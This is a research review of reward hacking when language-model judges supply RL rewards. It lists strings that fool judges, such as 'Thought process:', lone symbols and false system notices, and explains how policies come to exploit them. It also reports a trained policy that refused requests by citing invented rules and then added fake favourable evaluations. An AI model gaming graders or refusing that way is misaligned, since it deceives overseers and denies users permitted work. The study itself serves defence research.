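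A judge's verdict can depend on the required output format, even when the instructions ask for the same judgment. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections that determined such verdicts in five open models and found that a shared part forms the judgment, then separate parts convert it into each output format. The same internal judgment could therefore lead to different verdicts under Zhao and colleagues' YES/NO prompt and Lyu and colleagues' 1/0 prompt. Feldhus and colleagues did not test empty answers, so this is only a possible explanation for the conflict.

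### Evidence from inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a claim that most reviewers liked them, and recorded how the judge's hidden state changed. Adding the same change directly to the hidden state, with no cue in the text, reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting it from the hidden state for answers with cues restored normal scores, while random changes of the same size had much less effect. These experiments show that the change in the hidden state can cause the bias. However, the judges graded complete responses without reference answers, so the experiments did not test empty answers or judges that had the correct answer.

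*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden states often contain better information than its verdict. On MT-Bench, a public test of preferences between answers, the verdicts matched human choices 62.6% of the time, and predictions from the hidden states matched 75.6%. Answer order caused part of the gap, since averaging the verdicts over both orders raised the match to 69.7%. If the same is true of empty answers, a judge might represent the response as empty and still output YES. Researchers could test this by trying to detect empty responses from the hidden states of judges that accept them.

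Li and colleagues examined the hidden states of models checking answers against a reference. In three models, strings that changed the verdict from NO to YES shifted the final hidden state in similar directions. But the verdict depends directly on that state, so any string that changes the verdict to YES must shift the state towards YES. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a description of successful strings, not as the cause of their success.

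| Explanation | Main test | Result | Does the test isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge solves the problem | Remove the question | Qwen2.5-72B: 87.6 → 0.0% on GSM8K, 62.3 → 50.1% on NaturalReasoning | No, it also hides whether the reference is plausible |
| Model size | Compare seven Qwen2.5 models | Low at 0.5B, high at 1.5–3B, low at 7–14B, high at 32–72B | No, and the four stages remain untested |
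| Too little reasoning | Ask for reasoning and take five votes | Qwen2.5-72B: 51.4 → 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR; Qwen2.5-7B: 12.8 → 87.6% on GSM8K | No, prompt and sampling changed together |
| No empty answers in training | Add 20,000 opening sentences labelled NO | Average over all benchmarks: 1.1 → 0.1% | Yes for the added data, but not for the original cause |
| Resemblance to known keys | Try six similar phrases on GPT-4o | 4.8% to 50.0% on GSM8K | No, there were no unrelated phrases for comparison |
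| Prompt wording | Compare two question-free audits of Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" accepted on at most 12.1% of problems in one and 86% in the other | No, the problems and output limits also differed |

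## What does a policy learn when it is trained against a judge that has the correct answer?

A policy can stop answering questions even when its judge has the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues saw this in the training run that prompted their audit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with reference answers, using verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B as the reward. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. After training, 94.26% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of the policy's outputs as correct.

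The audit shows why this earned so much reward. Qwen2.5-72B accepts "Thought process:" on 67% of the questions in Multi-subject RLVR and 91% of those in GSM8K, so a policy that solved the problems would need that level of accuracy to earn as much. The phrase was probably also easy to find, because language models often begin a worked solution with a similar line, and the policy then only has to stop writing. Zhao and colleagues did not test how their policy found it.

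Other policies have collapsed in the same way. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs on MATH against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The other five did not, so a flaw in the judge doesn't determine what the policy will learn.

### Why training can miss a flaw

A flaw in the judge has no effect on training if the policy never writes the string that triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training policies on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The judge was a program rather than a language model. It could check the sums exactly, and they added known errors to it. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The program without the added errors then graded the policy on 500 new questions.

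| Error in the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
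| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker accepted both trigger words every time, but "Certainly" stalled training, while "python" destroyed the policy's ability to do the task. The policy mostly put "Certainly" in front of a correct calculation. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned full reward, training no longer favoured correct answers over wrong ones. With "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. One such response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

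To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a phrase's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here *S_t* is the set of sampled answers that contain the phrase *t*, and *A\** is the advantage each answer would get from a faultless checker. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are correct more often than other answers to the same questions. They then trained 51 policies, each against a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

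| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread along with it, and accuracy stalls below the level it could reach. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers is disastrous if it is common at the start of training. With "reason step by", for example, the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer. A rarer phrase of this kind can fade before it does harm, because correct answers also earn reward and seldom contain it.

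The policy may also never discover the flaw. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw. A policy that does write the trigger may still not exploit it if it works only some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues made "python" work only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed permanently. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word, and their accuracy rose almost as it did with a flawless checker, probably because a wrong answer containing "python" earned only 0.5 on average and genuine attempts to solve the problem soon earned more.

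These outcomes held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern. Unlike this checker, a real judge may have many flaws at once and may accept the same string on some questions but not on others.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

The view that verifiers need not be very accurate comes mainly from research on random errors, which did little damage in these experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies to write short Python programs and ran each program against three tests. In their main experiment, they inverted all the pass/fail results for a prompt with probability *p*, making a new random draw each time the prompt came up.

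With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score of 0.890 for *p* up to 20%. It was two points lower than the noise-free score at 30%, and dropped sharply once *p* reached 40%. These estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. The average advantage under this noise is therefore

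$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction at 20% noise, but disappears at 50%. Noise applied to each answer separately was more harmful, and it can also change the order of answers within a group. Inverting the results of a random 10% of individual programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

Tolerance to reward noise also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which other researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 75.9% without noise, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards inverted.

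The policy cannot exploit any of this noise. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, so rewording a wrong answer cannot make it more likely to pass. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or the answer, and triggerable if the policy can produce that feature. At the start of training, a checker that accepts a random half of all wrong answers has a far higher FPR than one that accepts any answer containing the word "python". But in the table above, the random checker lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about three points, compared with 85 for the "python" checker.

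A judge can also systematically reject some correct answers, and policies learn to avoid these rejections. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also tried two language models as judges. Each judge saw the program and its tests, including the expected outputs, and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy trained against a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached without noise. The policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. This usually indicates overoptimization, although each judge had only one run and nobody identified a particular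 exploit. The title's claim therefore holds for random errors at moderate rates, but it can fail when a weak language model is the judge.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

If a flaw matters only when the policy writes the right string and the judge accepts it, a developer could measure both before training. Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction. For each pattern, they calculated its exposure, the number of accepted answers of that kind to expect in one training step:

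$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of answers per step, which was 256 in their runs (32 prompts with eight answers each). They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

For example, in one run with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy wrote a lone "{" in 2.46% of its answers before training and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. At those rates, the policy would write "{" about 6.3 times per step and earn reward for about 4.3 of them, and write "Thought process:" about 1.7 times and earn reward for about 1.5. "Thought process:" would therefore look more dangerous by FPR alone, but "{" has about three times the exposure. The policy began to exploit "{" at step 40.

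The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such strings by itself. Even against a judge that accepted all of them, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, or about one rewarded exploit every 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the policy to write them more often, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the 14 strings from their audit. They divided the strings into three groups, with each string making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples depending on its group. They then rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so that each string appeared at every dose, whatever its false positive rate. Without this rotation, the strings that the judge accepts most often might also have been the ones that the policy writes most often, making it impossible to separate the two effects.

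They then measured propensities on 4,000 answers from each version of the policy on each set of problems, recorded their predictions, and ran GRPO for 300 steps. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no strings added. They checked 200 outputs every ten steps and counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted outputs with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

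The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false positive rate (FPR) in only six and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had the highest value on neither factor. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any of the main runs, and the policy exploited no patterns in the three controls.

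Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 core runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Exposure scored 0.974, the FPR alone 0.937 and propensity alone 0.847. Judge accuracy scored 0.379, so assuming that more accurate judges were safer was worse than guessing. The best example is R1-Distill-Verifier, which is more accurate than its base model but easier to fool. On hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and its base model in one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* had found the same order for these two judges.

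A weakness of the main runs was that the 14 strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two strings each, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, they chose one string with the higher propensity and the other with the higher FPR. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows one run per pair.

| Judge | String | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited from |
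|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | false system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

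In all six runs, the string with the higher exposure took hold first. The claim of a proof did not take hold first when the policy rarely wrote it, but it did when the policy wrote it more often, even though the judge's false positive rate for it was the same in both cases.

Exposure also predicts roughly when hacking starts. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first exploit took hold was about 280 divided by its exposure, which suggests that a policy needs a certain number of rewarded examples before a pattern spreads. For "{" in the worked example, the formula predicts step 62, but the exploit took hold at step 40. Hacking also started earlier than predicted in the other runs with two strings, though still within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

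### Hard problems, takeovers and blocked strings

All the hacking occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the strings in each.

The difference probably comes from GRPO, which gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. The exploited judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore changed the policy much more on hard problems. A string also becomes more common in the policy's answers only if the judge accepts it more often than the other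 answers. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems, which is far above its acceptance rate for genuine attempts at hard problems but no higher than its rate for genuine attempts at easy ones. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

The same comparison with the rest of the group explains why one exploit sometimes replaces another. In the worked example, "Thought process:" took hold ten steps after "{" and had displaced it by the end of the run. At first, both strings were compared mainly with honest answers, and "{" spread faster because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so only a string with a higher rate could gain on it. One exploit replaced another in six runs, and in all six the later string had the higher FPR. A string with a higher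 FPR can't take over if the policy has stopped writing it by then, as happened with "advanced algorithms" in one run. Exposure therefore predicts which exploit takes hold first, but not necessarily which one is most common at the end of the run.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the effect of blocking one string. They repeated four runs with a rule that rejected the string whatever the judge's verdict, and again recorded predictions in advance. In two of the runs, they blocked the string with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same string as before. In the other two, they blocked the string the policy had originally exploited, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure predicted the false system notice, but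 the judge accepted that string on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% for ordinary answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and did not spread.

This evidence comes from one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and 14 known strings. A larger policy might find exploits that are not on the list, and a propensity can't be measured for a pattern nobody has thought of. Fine-tuning planted the strings, so the runs show which available exploit becomes dominant, but not how a policy first comes to write one. There is no reason to expect the same threshold of 1.92 in other set-ups.

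### Errors that repeat across questions

Exposure uses an average FPR, so it doesn't distinguish between a judge that accepts one string on many questions and one that accepts a different wrong answer on each. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that this difference matters a great deal. They trained a network with only about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. With 64 questions and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of every answer at every step.

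The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. At one extreme, every question had its own accepted wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 questions shared the same one. The false positive rate on a fixed set of answers was identical in both cases. Before training, about 13% of the probability that the policy gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. After training, it was 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer and 16% when all questions shared one. True accuracy reached 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

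This happens because a network uses the same parameters for every question. Each question on which the verifier accepts an answer raises that answer's probability on all questions, and each question on which the verifier rejects it lowers that probability. A wrong answer that works on only one question is therefore made less likely by the other 63, while one that works on every question is never made less likely. Li, Pandey and Chen confirmed this by giving each question its own copy of the network, after which the number of questions that shared an error made almost no difference.

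The size of the effect depends on the learning rate. At the standard rate, the final share in runs with a fully shared error ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times that rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average, while training still suppressed errors confined to one question.

In the same experiment, Li, Pandey and Chen built a verifier with both a shared error and scattered ones. They compared two repairs that removed equally many false positives and so would look equal in an audit that only counted errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. With the larger steps, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

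This may help explain why master keys are so damaging. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" makes the same error on most questions, so training rewards the policy for the same trick on nearly every prompt. If a judge instead misreads a fraction in one problem, training on the other problems tends to correct the error. But the experiment used planted errors and a setup far removed from a real language model. Li, Pandey and Chen offer the idea as a hypothesis about larger systems that they have not yet tested.

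### Wrong answers in a format that GPT-4o accepted

The strings in these experiments contain no answer, but a policy can also exploit a judge by giving complete but wrong answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case that came up by accident while Su was training four models on each of four reward mixtures. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by grading each answer against the correct one. GPT-4o followed a long prompt with worked examples that OpenAI had written for another test, SimpleQA.

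For about 400 steps, nothing unusual happened. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, which was not used in training. One would expect such a sudden start when the reward can only be 1 or 0.

Su then checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. On HotpotQA, the figures were 50.7% and 16.0%. GPT-4o's acceptance rates in this check are much lower than the 95% on the training curves, and Su does not explain the difference. Chance does not explain the false positives, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts when Su ran it five times on the same answers.

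The answers had become longer and more elaborately formatted. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented "Key context". To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to answers from several policies without changing their content, and graded them again. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, the share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. For the policy that had already learned the style, the share on HotpotQA fell from 50.7% to 46.7%.

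The test supports Su's explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4o can supply many of the facts in question, so it may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Su doesn't report checking how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The search for matching words can also miss correct answers that are worded differently, though that could hardly explain a gap as large as 31.3% against 6.7%.

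Su later replaced the long prompt with a five-line one that has the judge check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The new prompt may not be the reason, because the new judge also had less randomness and a shorter output limit. Only one of 16 runs with the old judge had shown the problem, so the later runs might have avoided it with the old judge too.

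## When the two kinds of judge are tested side by side, which is hacked and how?

Several groups have trained the same policy against different judges to see which ones it exploits. Most compared generative judges that reason before giving a verdict with generative judges that don't. Only one group compared a scalar reward model with a generative one and looked for hacking, and that experiment also changed the training data and the update rule.

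### Verifiers that see the reference answer

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compared verifiers on mathematics problems with known answers. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and graded each answer in up to two stages. A program first compared the final answer with the reference. If the program rejected the answer, a language model then judged it, and that judgment decided the reward. The program almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% to 12% of correct ones, depending on the dataset, and the language model is there to recover them. This design does not protect against empty answers, because the program rejects them all and they then go to the language model.

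The researchers tested four language models, one at a time, in the second stage. Three reason before giving a verdict: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, General-Verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The fourth, xVerify-3B, gives only a verdict. The researchers made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of its own judgments of answers to 1,000 questions, keeping only judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. Of the correct answers that the program had rejected, the original model recognized 49% and the fine-tuned model 62%.

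| Second-stage judge | Reasons first | Fake answers accepted (average) | Hacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 12.3% | no |
| General-Verifier | yes | 7.7% | no |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | 18.8% | yes, from about step 450 |
| xVerify-3B | no | 0.4% | no |

With R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward jumped at around step 450 while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The best version of this policy averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% reached with the program alone. A policy trained with the untuned version of R1-Distill-Verifier averaged 57.3%. Hacking began at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and at about step 200 on science questions. The policy trained on science questions ended at 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its score before training.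 With General-Verifier, it reached 45.0% on the same test.

With xVerify-3B as the judge, the reward and GPT-4o's grades never differed by more than 0.004, such as 0.5555 and 0.5527 at step 550. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 6.9% to 21.7% and did not collapse late in training.

### How the policy fooled the reasoning verifier

The policy hacked R1-Distill-Verifier with either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one recorded case, the question was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The verifier's output described this answer as a set containing only 0.3, a number taken from the reference, then treated the set as equivalent to the number itself and accepted the answer. In another case, the verifier copied out the random characters and judged them equivalent to the reference without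 giving any argument.

The researchers then expanded these tricks into a test of 13 patterns and tried one string per pattern on each of 471 problems. Lyu and colleagues later reused the same patterns. Besides the six below, they include repeated approvals, single words such as "Correct", instructions to ignore the grading rules, ready-made verdicts and look-alike characters.

| Pattern | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Verifier | General-Verifier | Qwen2.5-72B | xVerify-3B |
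|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have checked the answer | 77.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Lone symbol | 44.4% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| False system notice | 41.6% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Web or text markup | 26.3% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Claim of special knowledge | 20.8% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Random characters | 5.5% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
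| Average of all 13 | 23.7% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

*Share of problems on which each verifier accepted the fake answer.*

*From Accuracy to Robustness* concludes that "generative" verifiers are more vulnerable than "discriminative" ones, and recommends the latter for training. These labels are misleading here. The paper calls xVerify discriminative because it doesn't reason before giving its verdict, but xVerify is a language model that writes a one-word verdict and has no scalar layer. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of generative judge.

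The paper gives two reasons why xVerify might be safer. A judge that writes reasoning gives the policy more text to influence, as the "{" example shows. Training a judge only on right and wrong verdicts may also teach it to ignore superficial features of an answer. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either because xVerify-3B also differs from R1-Distill-Verifier in size, starting model and training data.

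xVerify's lack of reasoning is unlikely to be its main protection, and its training as a verifier may matter more. Most of the judges in the audit by Zhao and colleagues also gave an immediate verdict, and Llama-3-70B still accepted four fifths of the master keys. Some judges that reason are also hard to fool. In this test, Qwen2.5-72B reasoned and accepted only 1.2% of the fake answers on average, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted each pattern on at most 4.9% of problems.

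It's also unclear why the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier but not the model it was fine-tuned from, even though that model accepted 23.6% of lone symbols. The researchers suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the untuned model's flaws. The later work on exposure suggests a more specific reason, since the fine-tuned model accepts "{" in particular far more often. The prompts also differed, since only the specially trained verifiers saw the question, and showing the question made judges easier to fool in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

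The policy in the successful xVerify run may never have tried the tricks. Lyu and colleagues ran a harder test, using a smaller version of xVerify and policies that they had fine-tuned to write 14 such strings. In six runs, no policy learned to exploit the smaller xVerify.

### A gold standard that was fooled too

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges on tasks with no reference answer. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it gives a score from 0 to 9. Its scores for answers to a wide range of instructions provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. The researchers used these judges to train policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and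 Qwen3-4B, then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

The non-reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold standard's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, a method called distillation, and then trained further with GRPO. If *s* is the gold standard's score and *ŝ* the judge's, the reward in this second stage was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

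with −1 for an output that contained no valid score. A judge that was three points off still received 0.89. The GRPO stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%, so most of what they learned about judging came from the gold standard's reasoning.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for scalar models. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their score from the gold standard rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, but larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger scalar models had.

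Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with four KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge at all four.

On the scores alone, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem and produce excellent policies. Policies trained against them also reached almost the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold standard kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

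The answers themselves were bad. The Llama policy had learned to refuse requests by citing an invented rule, then add text made to look like a favourable evaluation of the refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, and the gold standard gave the refusal a 9.

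The gold standard's instructions already marked where each answer began and ended, and required a very low score for anything written to manipulate the grade. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different grader, GPT-4.1, which the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 uses to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts. Among models not trained against these judges, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 36.4%. The Llama policy scored lower on technical prompts, at 39.1%, and the two Qwen policies didn't match its results on the benchmark.

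### What the gold standard's score measures here

A gold standard exposes hacking only if it rejects the answers that the training judge wrongly accepts. If both score a worthless refusal 9, the gap between their scores is zero and the comparison doesn't reveal the hacking.

The experiment therefore shows whether a trick that fools the training judge also fools the gold standard. The tricks that policies learned against non-reasoning judges mostly failed to fool the gold standard, so it caught them. The trick learned against reasoning judges fooled the gold standard too, and was discovered only when people read the answers. Policies hacked both kinds of judge, and the high gold-standard scores of policies trained with reasoning judges aren't evidence that their answers were better.

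Some of the slow improvement in the first several hundred steps may have been real. We can't tell from the gold standard's scores, because either a better answer or a partly successful trick could raise them.

Liu and colleagues also varied the judges to find out why the reasoning judges were so effective on the gold standard's scale. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha measures how closely two graders' scores match, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

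| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold standard's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | never becomes high |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | never becomes high |
| 8B, reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | worst hacking of the three lengths |
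| 8B, reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| 8B, reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | keeps rising to a very high level |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 85.9 | keeps rising to a very high level |

Distillation mattered most. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard almost as well (85.1 against 85.9), but policies trained against it got high scores only from the judge itself. Policies trained against two other reasoning judges also failed to score highly with the gold standard. An original Qwen3-4B model, with no training as a judge, produced only small gains. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter judge, policies' gold-standard scores still fell after peaking, though they peaked higher and fell less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

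Rubrics didn't have the same effect as distillation. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used the gold standard's rubrics both in its own training and in training the policies. It had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still hacked it.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers ran the gold standard at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and trained a judge to imitate each version. Policies hacked the low-effort judge most severely, while those trained with the high-effort judge got the highest gold-standard scores. Longer reasoning also made the judges more accurate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and accuracy.

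Judges that compared two answers showed the same pattern as judges that scored one answer at a time. The policy trained with a non-reasoning comparison judge got worse by the gold standard, even though that judge agreed with the gold standard on 90.0% of a fixed set of answer pairs. The policy trained with a reasoning comparison judge, which agreed on 94.8%, did very well. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It again did so by deceiving the grader, GPT-4.1, this time partly by inventing requirements that its own answer met and that the grader mistook for the user's.

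Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that judges benefit from learning the reasoning behind a score as well as the score. The very high gold-standard scores could also arise because a judge that imitates the gold standard's reasoning may make the same mistakes, so a trick that works on one also works on the other. A judge that develops its own reasoning through GRPO would have different weaknesses, and the gold standard would give low scores to a policy that exploited them. This would explain why distillation mattered so much more than measured agreement. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had learned from.

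### An experiment with the opposite result

The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues favoured the non-reasoning judges instead. It used online DPO, an update rule that makes the story the judge chose more likely relative to the one it rejected. In five of the eight matched settings, the 95% interval for the non-reasoning judge's advantage was entirely above zero, though these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

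The clearest case of hacking involved a reasoning judge and a policy with 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3 reasoning judge had a slightly higher gold-standard rating of 542.

The story experiment conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' results than it appears to. Its reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, without distillation from another model's reasoning. This is close to the undistilled condition in the other experiment, where policies also hacked the reasoning judges and the gold standard could detect it. Both experiments suggest that reasoning alone doesn't protect a judge from hacking. The main runs in the story experiment also lasted only about 460 steps, whereas the deceptive refusals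 in the other experiment took over only after 700 or more, under a different update rule.

In both experiments, the judges trained to resemble the gold standard did better. In one, these judges had copied the gold standard's reasoning, and in the other they shared its format and training method. Grading both sets of policies with a reasoning and a non-reasoning gold standard would test whether this resemblance explains the results, and using human graders would be a better test.

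A high rating in the story experiment also didn't guarantee variety. In one of the settings with a non-reasoning judge, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its rating peaked. The gold standard compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize a policy for repeating itself across many stories.

### Is there a scaling law for generative reward models?

For scalar models, Gao and colleagues could predict how the gold score rises and falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. No one appears to have established such a law for generative reward models. The closest result is a formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to the ratings of their policies:

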